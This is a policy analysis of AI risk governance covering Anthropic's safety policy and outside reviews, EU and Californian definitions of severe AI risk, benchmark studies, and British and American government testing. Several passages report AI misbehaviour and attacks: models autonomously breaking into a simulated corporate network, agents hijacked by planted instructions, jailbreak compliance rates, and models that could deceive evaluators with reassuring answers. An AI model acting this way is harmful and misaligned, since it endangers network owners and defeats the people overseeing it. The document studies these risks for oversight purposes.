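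Anthropic argues that the overall danger depends on every developer. If one company stopped while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that stopped could no longer do frontier safety research. This argument is strong when several developers compete closely, but all of them can make it, and if they all accept it, none will stop. It also depends on the claim that Anthropic's presence at the frontier makes other developers safer, and no framework tries to measure whether that is true. Anthropic acknowledged in its policy that no developer had yet paused while less careful ones moved ahead.

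Barnett and Thiergart raise a more basic objection in their paper on the limits of evaluations, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt to the race towards superintelligence. They argue that tests cannot reliably forecast what future models will be able to do. If they are right, a company can't safely wait for a model to cross a threshold before acting. Anthropic avoids part of this problem because it now acts on expected progress instead of waiting for test results, but this means relying on forecasts, which Barnett and Thiergart would presumably trust even less.

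The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a lapse disclosed in the August report. Anthropic introduced filters in May 2025 to stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but they did not run on conversations with contractors until April 2026. The number of conversations measures exposure, not harm, and contractors are probably less dangerous than the general public. Still, a safeguard test on the public product could have given an excellent result throughout those eleven months, so an evaluation of a model needs to be accompanied by an audit of the company. The case also counts in favour of the new reports, in which Anthropic has to disclose such lapses.

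Anthropic plans to have outside reviewers check roughly once a year whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. They will not assess the results, so a company could pass the review even if it followed the procedures and still made a disastrous decision.

### Whether outside reviews change anything

Anthropic lets outside reviewers comment on a Risk Report but not veto it. Its executives approve the report before they send it to the board and the trust. Reviewers receive it within a week of when the board does and have 30 days to comment, so their criticism may well arrive after the decision. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier.

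If the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for an outside review of all or part of a report, Anthropic has to arrange one, though the review may be private. Anthropic must also complete a full review whenever a report has significant redactions and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the automated-research threshold. The November filing makes it hard to tell which models count as "highly capable". Anthropic has met the threshold because of models it has not yet built, but it judged in the system card that the newest model it had released did not meet the threshold.

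There is some evidence that METR's reviews in 2026 influenced Anthropic. In May, METR found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the argument neglected the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR also had access to five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In July, Anthropic revised the threshold because of issues that had "come up in discussion". On 5 November, METR published its finding that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, and five days later Anthropic declared the threshold met.

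The order of events suggests that METR mattered, but doesn't prove it. Anthropic had written on 2 November that it might soon meet the threshold, and it had the right to redact METR's text before publication, so it probably knew in advance what the text would contain. Both organisations were examining the same data and could have reached the same view independently.

Companies can also influence their reviewers. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review for METR or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and they made only minor changes after its feedback, none of which affected their conclusions. Still, reviewers who know that the company can block publication may soften their wording from the start.

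The changes after METR's reviews were to a definition and a public declaration. If Anthropic delayed a release or added an unplanned safeguard because a reviewer objected, that would be much stronger evidence of influence.

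## Severe AI risk in European and Californian law

The European Union and California have written definitions of severe AI risk into law, so companies cannot revise them the way Anthropic twice revised its own threshold for automated research in 2026. The EU's AI Act calls such risk "systemic" and requires developers to assess and reduce it. California's SB 53 calls it "catastrophic" and mainly requires developers to publish how they deal with it.

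### The European definition

The AI Act defines risk in the usual way, by probability and severity, according to the European Commission's *Article 3*, a page of the Act's definitions. A systemic risk also has to meet three conditions:

1. It is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute's annotated copy of the Act explains these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
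2. It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
3. Its effects can spread at scale along the value chain, from the developer through the companies that build on the model to their customers.

The Act sets no minimum number of deaths or financial loss, so its definition covers less severe harms than OpenAI's. But the first condition narrows it considerably. If a model unfairly marks down job applicants from one ethnic group, its developer can argue that the risk is not specific to the most advanced models, because much weaker ones do this too. The developer can make this argument however many applicants lose out. Help with making a nerve agent meets the condition more easily, because weaker models are worse at it.

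The duties apply only to developers of models with high-impact capabilities. Under Article 51 of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a model can qualify through technical evaluation or by a decision of the Commission. The Act also presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's safety rules assumed that 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, and warned that hundreds of models might pass the computing threshold within a few years.

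### Two routes to an assessment

The European Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025 to explain how developers can comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the code's *Safety & Security Chapter* the clearest account to date of how the EU expects developers to test their models. The chapter sets out two ways a risk can come up for assessment.

On the first route, the developer lists risks that its model might pose to health, safety, security, rights or society. It then decides which are systemic by checking them against the Act's three conditions and considering features such as how quickly the harm could occur and how hard it would be to reverse. A slow, reversible harm can still qualify under the Code, whereas OpenAI's framework requires harm to be instantaneous or irremediable.

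On the second route, the developer has no such decision to make. Everyone who signs the Code must assess four risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** enabling attacks or accidents, for instance by making weapons much easier to obtain
- **Loss of control:** people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- **Cyber offence:** enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure
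- **Harmful manipulation:** enabling the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or important decision-makers

Once a risk counts as systemic, the developer must test for it with state-of-the-art methods, estimate its probability and severity, and withhold the model if the risk is unacceptable. Outside evaluators normally have to test the model too. For the four listed risks, the developer must also define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. For other systemic risks, the developer can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

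OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires a risk to be measurable before the company will track it. The Code reverses this order by listing manipulation as a risk and then requiring the developer to find a way to measure it, which helps to explain why manipulation returned in OpenAI's compliance document.

### Rights and society in the Code

The first route is broad as written. When developers compile their list, they must draw on examples that include public mental health, discrimination, privacy, the environment, animal welfare, economic security, democratic processes and the concentration of power. The examples also include sexual images of children and non-consensual intimate images. Under the Code, developers are also to consider whether a model has a discriminatory bias or could cause persistent and serious infringements of fundamental rights.

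But a signatory only has to consider these examples. If it concludes that none of them is a systemic risk, the Code does not require it to test for them. It must describe how it reached that conclusion in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except those that national security laws require. The public gets a summary only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell how carefully a developer examined discrimination before ruling it out.

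The Code's incident-reporting rules cover much smaller harms. A signatory that learns its model was involved in a single death has ten days to tell the AI Office, and fifteen days for serious harm to someone's mental health or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. These reports could alert the AI Office to a harm even if the developer never tested for it. But they depend on somebody noticing the model's part in the harm, which is much easier after a cyberattack than after thousands of unfair rejections.

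### What is binding in late 2026

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks is binding, so a developer that does not sign must comply in another way. Most of the relevant developers have signed, according to the European Commission, and the AI Office has held technical discussions with them about their practices.

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to models, order a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*).

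The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, did not change these dates. It did postpone the Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that decide who gets into a school or training course. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date for many of them as 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. The best argument for leaving the case of the job applicants in the earlier example out of systemic risk is that the high-risk rules would deal with it, but those rules do not yet apply.

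### California's definition, clause by clause

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The text of the law, archived by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk by several conditions, all of which must be met.

| Part | What the law requires |
|---|---|
| Likelihood | A "foreseeable and material" risk, with no percentage given |
| Source | A developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model |
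| Causation | The activity will "materially contribute" to the harm, though it need not be the only cause |
| Severity | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property losses above $1 billion |
| Concentration | The harm arises from a single incident |
| Conduct | The model gives expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or carries out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user |

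The crimes are murder, assault, extortion and theft, including theft by deception. Property can be intangible, so a stolen bank balance counts.

California's law does not count the risk from information that people could find in much the same form without an AI model. It also excludes harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm, and lawful activity of the federal government. The EU's Act leaves out military uses.

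California's conduct clause applies only when a model acts without human oversight. If a criminal directs a model step by step through an attack on a hospital network, that direction is still human oversight, even though it is malicious. On a plain reading, the attack therefore falls outside the definition, even if more than 50 patients die. The EU's definition of cyber offence covers the attack because the model enabled it. California's list also omits voter manipulation.

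The law does not ban models that meet the definition, but it requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The maximum penalty is $1 million per breach, much less than the EU's maximum.

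### One attack and many separate deaths

An earlier version of the bill covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. That version required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries. The legislature lowered the threshold to more than 50 but removed "scheme, or course of conduct". Three hypothetical cases show how much this narrower wording matters.

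| Case | Total harm | Does it meet California's definition? |
|---|---|---|
| A terrorist group uses a model's expert help to release a nerve agent once | 51 deaths | Yes |
| An unsupervised AI agent tricks 2 million people out of $1,000 each | $2 billion | Unclear, because a court might see one fraud or 2 million |
| A chatbot with 500 million users contributes to one extra suicide a year for every million users | 500 deaths a year | No |

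The chatbot in the last case causes nearly ten times as many deaths as the nerve agent, and it does so every year. These deaths fall outside the definition for two reasons. Each is a separate incident, and the model has not helped with a weapon, committed one of the listed crimes or evaded anyone's control. Restoring the words "course of conduct" would probably cover the fraud but would still exclude the suicides. To include them, the legislature would also have to change the list of conduct.

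California would not require the developer to report these deaths either. An incident is reportable only if a catastrophic risk materialises, if the theft or alteration of model weights or a loss of control over a model injures someone, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely.

In the EU, the developer would have to consider public mental health when listing possible risks, and would have to report any death in which it knew its model was involved. Whether it had to test for the problem would depend on its own initial judgement about the first condition. The developer could plausibly argue that the deaths result from how many people use the chatbot, and that a less advanced model would have caused them too. A critic could reply, also plausibly, that better models hold people's attention for longer.

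The single-incident rule has a reasonable basis. Investigators can usually establish what caused a nerve-agent attack, but one extra suicide per million users would be very hard to detect against the normal variation in suicide rates. A developer could not easily know whether it was breaking a law that covered such deaths. The difficulty of detecting them is a reason to leave them out of a law that imposes fines, but it also strengthens the case for collecting better data on them.

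### How the Code's categories compare with popular benchmarks

The Code requires developers to test for its four risks, but good tests may not exist. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) checked how well popular benchmarks cover the Code's lists of capabilities and propensities (tendencies). They reviewed the documents of five leading developers and chose five widely used benchmarks, leaving out tests of coding and mathematics. They also added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer test written by experts. The six benchmarks contain 194,955 questions.

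Experts first labelled a sample of 597 questions, marking every capability or propensity that each one tested. The researchers compared three AI models' labels with the experts' labels and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed most closely, to label the whole collection. Its agreement score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities.

| Category | Questions | Share of all questions | Average share per benchmark |
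|---|---|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (make up false information) | 104,640 | 53.7% | 61.6% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 28.9% | 17.2% |
| Lack of reliability | 36,258 | 18.6% | 31.2% |
| Manipulation, persuasion or deception | 642 | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Offensive cyber capability | 31 | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capability | 17 | 0.01% | 0.004% |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0% | 0% |
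| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Automating AI research | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The shares overlap because a question can have several labels. The last column weights each benchmark equally so that MMLU, an exam-style test with 115,700 questions, does not dominate the others.

Prandi and colleagues assigned 844 labels to loss of control, 813 of them for misalignment. The questions labelled as misalignment mostly test knowledge of ethical theories, and a model that answers them correctly may still resist being shut down. The other 31 labels amount to about one for every 6,300 questions.

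The study's high coverage figures require as much caution as its low ones. Its 88.2% figure for harmful manipulation includes every question about hallucination and bias, though only 642 questions directly concern manipulation or persuasion. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, where the study counts a wrong answer to an exam question as a hallucination.

The labels for Humanity's Last Exam look doubtful too. Gemini marked 1,852 of the exam's 2,500 questions as tests of whether a model tends to use its capabilities harmfully. The questions are academic, and it is hard to see how an answer about mathematics could reveal such a tendency. Gemini also labelled 1,852 questions for hallucination and 1,855 for unreliability, so it may have routinely given the same questions all three labels.

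The zeros are more believable because nobody designed an exam like MMLU to detect self-replication. They show that the benchmarks developers cited most often in 2025 could not demonstrate compliance with the Code. Developers may still be testing for loss of control in other ways, since Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies use confidential tests by outside evaluators such as METR, which the study did not cover. The study's list of 13 capabilities also omits one in the final Code, the capability to cause serious infringements of fundamental rights, so it gives no figure for how well benchmarks cover that.

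### A letter grade for systemic risk

To build an index released in September 2026, a group called EuroSafeAI started from the Code's four risks and looked for benchmarks to fit them. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) describe in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* how the index turns 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks into grades for 18 models and their developers. The index is not an official assessment, and they do not intend it to certify that a company complies with the law.

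The index improves on a simple benchmark score by testing each request in several wordings and in an invented workplace with instructions and documents. In one example, Llama 4 Maverick refused a plain request to create an AI that spreads propaganda against feminist movements, but began to outline a plan when the request appeared to come from a consulting firm working for a government.

Users can see a model's average score or a worst-case score, which counts only the worst response to each item. Worst-case scores are 14 to 37 points lower. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B both average about 72, but Llama's worst-case score is 36 and Gemma's is 50. A security tester would care more about the worst-case scores.

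Anthropic has the highest overall grade, a B+, and Mistral the lowest, an F+. The evidence behind the letters varies a great deal.

The loss-of-control grade is based entirely on one benchmark. The model picks from set answers to questions such as whether it wants more power or would help other AI systems against the people in charge. Anthropic's B+ therefore means that its models usually chose the reassuring answer. A model that intended to deceive its operators would presumably choose it too. Bench-2-CoP found no questions on evading oversight or self-replication, and the benchmark used for this grade does not test those abilities either.

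For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, the grade comes from two benchmarks that measure whether models refuse dangerous requests. The index also displays a third benchmark, which measures how much hazardous knowledge a model has, but leaves it out of the grade. A low score on this benchmark means a lot of hazardous knowledge, and every developer scores below 10 out of 100. If all three benchmarks counted equally, Anthropic's score would fall from 85.7 (A−) to 59.8 (C+).

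Leaving it out is defensible, because a model that can answer advanced chemistry questions may still refuse to help someone poison people. But the Code requires developers to define their risk tiers in terms of capabilities, whereas the grade mostly reflects how models behave with their safeguards on.

A slider lets users add general capability to the calculation:

score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

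Here s is the safety score, c measures capability, and w is the weight the user gives to capability. Take a capable model with s = 80 and c = 64, and a weak one with s = 60 and c = 20. The capable model leads by 80 to 60 when w is 0, but the weak model leads by about 69 to 54 when w is 0.5. Either ranking can be reasonable, depending on whether the user worries more about today's refusals or about what happens if those refusals fail.

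The benchmarks under harmful manipulation include several on political values, such as how a model rates democratic and autocratic leaders. Unlike Google's experiments, none of them measures whether people change their minds after talking to the model.

Emmerson and colleagues disclose these limits, and users can trace each grade to its benchmarks. But in their survey of 21 people, 20 said they understood what the score represented and only 10 said they understood what it did not represent.

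### What developers' own frameworks promise

Both laws rely on frameworks that the developers write. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own published framework, so the law's strength depends heavily on what the developer commits to there.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve of these documents against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". One researcher did the initial scoring for most of the criteria, another did it for the governance criteria, and two more reviewed the results.

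Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. A framework that matched the best company score on each criterion would reach 54%, so companies could improve a great deal by copying one another.

Two of the weakest areas concern the risks that the frameworks leave out. No company scored above 10% on having a process to find kinds of risk it had not already listed. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% on explaining why they excluded a known risk. A company that does not explain its exclusions well cannot easily show that it considered an excluded harm, let alone that it had good reasons for excluding it.

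The scores are based on what companies have written down, so they may underrate a company with good unpublished practices and overrate one that ignores its promises. The researchers disclose that their employer, SaferAI, had helped to write G42's framework, which placed third. They scored Anthropic's policy as it stood before the 2026 overhaul.

The result shows that SB 53 gives developers an incentive to make vague commitments. A developer can be fined for failing to run specific tests it promised, but a promise to "consider appropriate measures" is much harder to break. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. The Code handles this better because it tells signatories what their frameworks must contain.

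### The case for narrow duties

Lawmakers had practical reasons for concentrating on a few severe risks. California's governor had vetoed a more ambitious bill in 2024, and the legislature wrote in SB 53 that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. An earlier version of SB 53, described in a California State Assembly analysis, would have required annual outside audits from 2030. The legislature dropped that requirement, and the final law requires developers only to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk.

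Enforcement is another reason for a short list, because a regulator with a small technical staff can examine a few serious dangers properly but a long list only superficially. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found the AI Office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. If the office cannot check thorough assessments of four risks, requiring assessments of ten more would mostly produce paperwork.

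Other laws cover different harms. California enacted more than a dozen AI laws in 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). In January 2026, the European Commission opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act after manipulated sexual images made with its Grok tool appeared on the platform. An EU ban on AI systems that generate such images without consent took effect on 2 December, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) had reported it would. A ban is probably a better remedy for this harm than another risk assessment, because showing that the images are harmful doesn't require an elaborate test.

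The argument is weaker where the other law is missing or late, as with the EU's postponed rules on high-risk systems. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, also find that the Act does too little to ensure that AI agents make fair decisions and that people have equal access to the agents' benefits. They warn that developers' discretion and industry's role in setting standards could weaken the existing rules.

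### Whether the list becomes a ceiling

Critics of mandatory risk lists fear that companies will test only for the listed risks. EuroSafeAI's index shows how this can happen without bad faith. Its designers wanted to give the public useful evidence about systemic risk, so they based its categories on the Code's four risks, and discrimination and privacy have no separate category. A company that wants a better grade therefore has no reason to work on either. The Code's first route was supposed to prevent this, but it relies on companies to look beyond familiar risks, and their frameworks scored close to zero on that.

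There is little evidence, however, that the list has reduced testing. Most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored covered between two and four risk areas, and many left out manipulation. The Code's list is longer than those companies' own lists. A list can raise the minimum for companies that would otherwise do little while discouraging others from going beyond it, but so far the first effect is easier to see.

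The AI Office could reduce the second effect without adding risks to the list. Developers already have to tell it how they identified systemic risks. If it asked them to publish the risks they rejected, with reasons, researchers could challenge a weak argument for excluding mental health or discrimination before the harm occurred. This would take far fewer resources than a new round of tests, and little of the information would help an attacker.

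By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The law does not require the department to review the definition of "catastrophic risk", so it is easier to update which developers the law covers than which harms it covers.

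## Government testing in Britain and the United States

European and Californian regulators rely mostly on tests that developers run or commission, but Britain and the United States also have government institutes that run their own tests. Each country announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and by June 2025 both institutes had dropped "Safety" from their names.

### Britain's original priorities

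The British institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Its founding document, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), defines AI safety as understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI. The harms can be deliberate or accidental, affect one person or the whole world, and be physical, psychological, social or economic. The document defines AI security much more narrowly, as protecting AI systems from attackers who want to disrupt, damage or steal them.

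Under the heading "Evaluation priorities", DSIT listed four areas for the first tests:

- dual-use capabilities, such as help with cybercrime, weapons or disinformation
- societal impacts, including psychological effects, manipulation, loss of privacy, biased outputs and systemic discrimination
- the strength of safeguards
- loss of control

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said the institute would explore risks ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

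DSIT was modest about what the tests could achieve. The institute would not declare any system "safe" or take responsibility for releases, and it needed developers' cooperation to get access to their models. DSIT also argued that only governments can test for some national security threats, because the work requires very sensitive knowledge. This is probably the best reason for such an institute to concentrate on security, since universities can study harms such as biased advice without classified information.

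The AI Safety Institute (2024) nevertheless studied biased advice itself, in an experiment published in February 2024. A language model played a teenager's friend and recommended a career, while the researchers varied the teenager's sex and the parents' occupations. For a teenager who liked French and history, the advice depended heavily on the parents' wealth. If they were affluent, 93% of the model's recommendations were for diplomat and only 4% for historian. If they were less affluent, the shares were 13% and 74%.

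This is a better designed test of harm than most refusal benchmarks, because the researchers chose an outcome that would affect what the user earned. But it was only a demonstration that the institute had prepared for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, and the institute cautioned that the summit material was not robust evaluation research. The institute also said it was expanding its tests of societal impacts, and it had hired Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, to lead them.

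### From safety to security

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the AI Security Institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that the name reflected a focus on serious risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on "issues such as bias or freedom of speech". A new team would work on criminal misuse with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing.

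"Security" in the institute's new name means protecting the country and its citizens, not protecting AI systems from attack. Under DSIT's 2023 definitions, a model that helps a terrorist make a weapon is an AI safety problem, even though the harm is deliberate, because the model is not the target. The institute therefore now uses "security" for part of what it used to call safety.

The government presented the change as a clarification. Kyle's written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), described the security risks as priorities that the team had "always focussed on". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, also said its focus had been on security from the start (Meyer, 2025, *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*). A DSIT spokesperson went further, saying, "Bias and freedom of speech have never been priorities for the Institute" (UKTN, *AI Safety Institute rebrand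 is a ‘downgrade’ of ethics standards*).

The spokesperson's claim is fair about freedom of speech but wrong about bias, which DSIT had listed under "Evaluation priorities". Hogarth's claim is easier to defend, because weapons and cyberattacks were prominent from the start. But Meyer notes that the institute had also invited grant applications on how AI might manipulate public opinion or reinforce bias in transport and emergency services.

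Since the change, the AI Security Institute has published *Our Research Agenda*, which lists six areas of risk. Two of them, human influence and societal resilience, are about effects on people and institutions. The institute's *Navigating the uncharted* sets out four priorities for the societal resilience team: overreliance on AI in critical decisions, emotional dependence, fraud and crime, and instability in financial markets.

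| Subject | Priorities in 2023 | Priorities after the change of name |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological and cyber misuse | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes, under "autonomous systems" |
| Manipulation and persuasion | Yes | Yes, under "human influence" |
| Psychological effects | Yes | Yes, at least emotional dependence |
| Financial instability | Not listed | Yes |
| Privacy | Yes | Not listed |
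| Bias and discrimination | Yes | Not listed, and excluded by the minister |

The AI Security Institute has also continued its social research. In April 2026 it published research on reducing sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. The institute therefore kept much more of its social research than its new name suggests, and mainly dropped the part most likely to cause a political argument.

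Loss of control also remained part of the institute's work. Meyer reported in February 2025 that the institute no longer appeared to be focusing on this risk, but Kyle wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves". The institute has since built 50 tasks to test whether a model could copy itself across the internet.

### Who tests for bias now

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, told The Independent that the narrower remit risked leaving "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed". He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction could turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact told UKTN that if the government stopped examining the data used to train models, it would leave decisions about that data to the most powerful internet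 platforms.

The government replied that other parts of DSIT deal with bias. Kyle cited the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance, which means checking that organisations are adopting AI responsibly.

A division of labour is reasonable in principle. Specialists in biological weapons aren't the right people to judge a recruitment tool, and discrimination often depends on how an employer or a council uses a model. But Kyle did not say that either programme would test frontier models before release, and the institute's special advantage is that developers let it do so. The career-advice experiment needed little more than a language model and a set of invented teenagers, so continuing it on each new model would have cost far less than building a simulated company network.

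The institute's current criteria also give priority to risks that are either severe and widespread or a threat to national security, that advanced AI makes worse, and that suit a government research body. Biased career advice could be widespread, but it fits these criteria poorly because each instance is mild and weaker models give it too. The EU's requirement that a systemic risk be specific to the most capable models also tends to exclude harms that weaker models cause.

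### The hardest simulated network

On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute announced that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model has to break into by itself (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

Zero Energy imitates the office network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute spent five months on it, working with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The designers had deliberately left a weak route for models to find in earlier ranges, but did not do so in this one. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the purpose was to test whether a model could find and use a route without human help.

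The main score was whether the model solved the range. The institute also recorded how long each solution took and what it cost in model usage.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The "five hours" in the headlines comes from GPT-6.2 Astra's best run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The typical run took nearly three times as long, but $168 is still a trivial sum for a criminal group. The models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. The institute had not seen models do this in its ranges before.

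Twelve successes in twelve independent runs would give 95% confidence that the true success rate on this network is at least 78%. That figure applies only to this network, because all twelve runs used it. Testing the model on twelve different networks would have been much more informative about how often it could break into real ones, but each test network would have taken months to build.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives a fuller account of the conditions. Several made the task easier than a real attack:

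- The models ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public product.
- Zero Energy had automated security controls, but no security team was watching and responding.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended. They had no login details, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold.

Other conditions may have made the test harder. The models had no internet access and no employees to trick. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems, so the models had fewer ways in but less to search. The institute calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because a model that solves every run might also have solved a harder test.

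### What the result says about real attacks

The AI Security Institute switches safeguards off to measure the most a model can do, as it explained in a post about an earlier cyber test. Its results therefore don't measure how often a customer could get the same help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody can combine this figure with the institute's to estimate the chance of a successful attack, because an attack takes many requests, and one refusal might stop it or the attacker might rephrase and continue.

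The absence of defenders matters at least as much. Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model succeeded on every task in simulated network attacks (up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol) and in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities (up from 85%). On evasion tasks, it scored 52%, against 51% for the older model. GPT-6 Astra had improved at the abilities that Zero Energy tests but barely at evasion, which matters most when defenders are watching.

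Irregular also saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened" targets. The institute describes Zero Energy as hardened, but the two evaluators probably mean different things by the word. Irregular still concluded that attackers using GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, so the disagreement is about how well the best-protected organisations would withstand such attacks, which cannot be determined from either test.

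Zero Energy measures a serious hazard. Estimating expected harm would also require knowing how many attackers can use such a model without effective safeguards, how quickly defenders would notice them, and what the attackers would do once inside. A score of "solved" would be the same whether the network belonged to a toy company or a hospital, although a break-in at the hospital could kill people. In the next version, the institute plans to separate starting points outside and inside the network, which will fix the setup error but still won't measure expected harm.

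The result is still useful for decisions that have to be made now. The National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience, which is sensible advice even if the true danger is several times smaller than the score suggests. The test may also have influenced the precautions OpenAI took when it released GPT-6.2 Astra, but the order of events doesn't show that it did. The institute finished testing the model on 13 November, before the launch. Four days later the company published the system card, which rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in OpenAI's framework, and the institute's results became public two weeks after that. OpenAI told the Guardian that it had launched the model with tighter cyber safeguards and extra vetting for people who wanted broader access.

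### The American institute and Chinese models

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The renamed centre was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It was also to look for security flaws and "malign foreign influence" in AI systems from rival countries.

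In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House asked the Commerce Department to evaluate Chinese frontier models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points. This request brought political content into a security agency's tests. The plan also called for removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's voluntary framework for managing AI risk.

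CAISI published its evaluation of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek at the end of September 2025, with four American models for comparison. It scored political narratives beside security flaws:

- **Hijacking:** agents running DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those running American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their material.
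- **Jailbreaks:** the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.
- **Narratives:** DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives.

The first two results describe failures that would matter to users in any country. The third measures bias, which Britain had just told its own institute not to work on. Testing for bias is legitimate, since a model that repeats a government's falsehoods to millions of people could do real damage. But CAISI looked for only one government's falsehoods, so an American model would not have lost points for repeating a false claim by American officials.

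Putting the three results in one report also makes them look more alike than they are. Reducing hijacking is uncontroversial, but deciding which statements about Taiwan are "misleading" requires a political judgement. A reader in another country might want to see the questions before trusting the ratio.

### Tests of political neutrality

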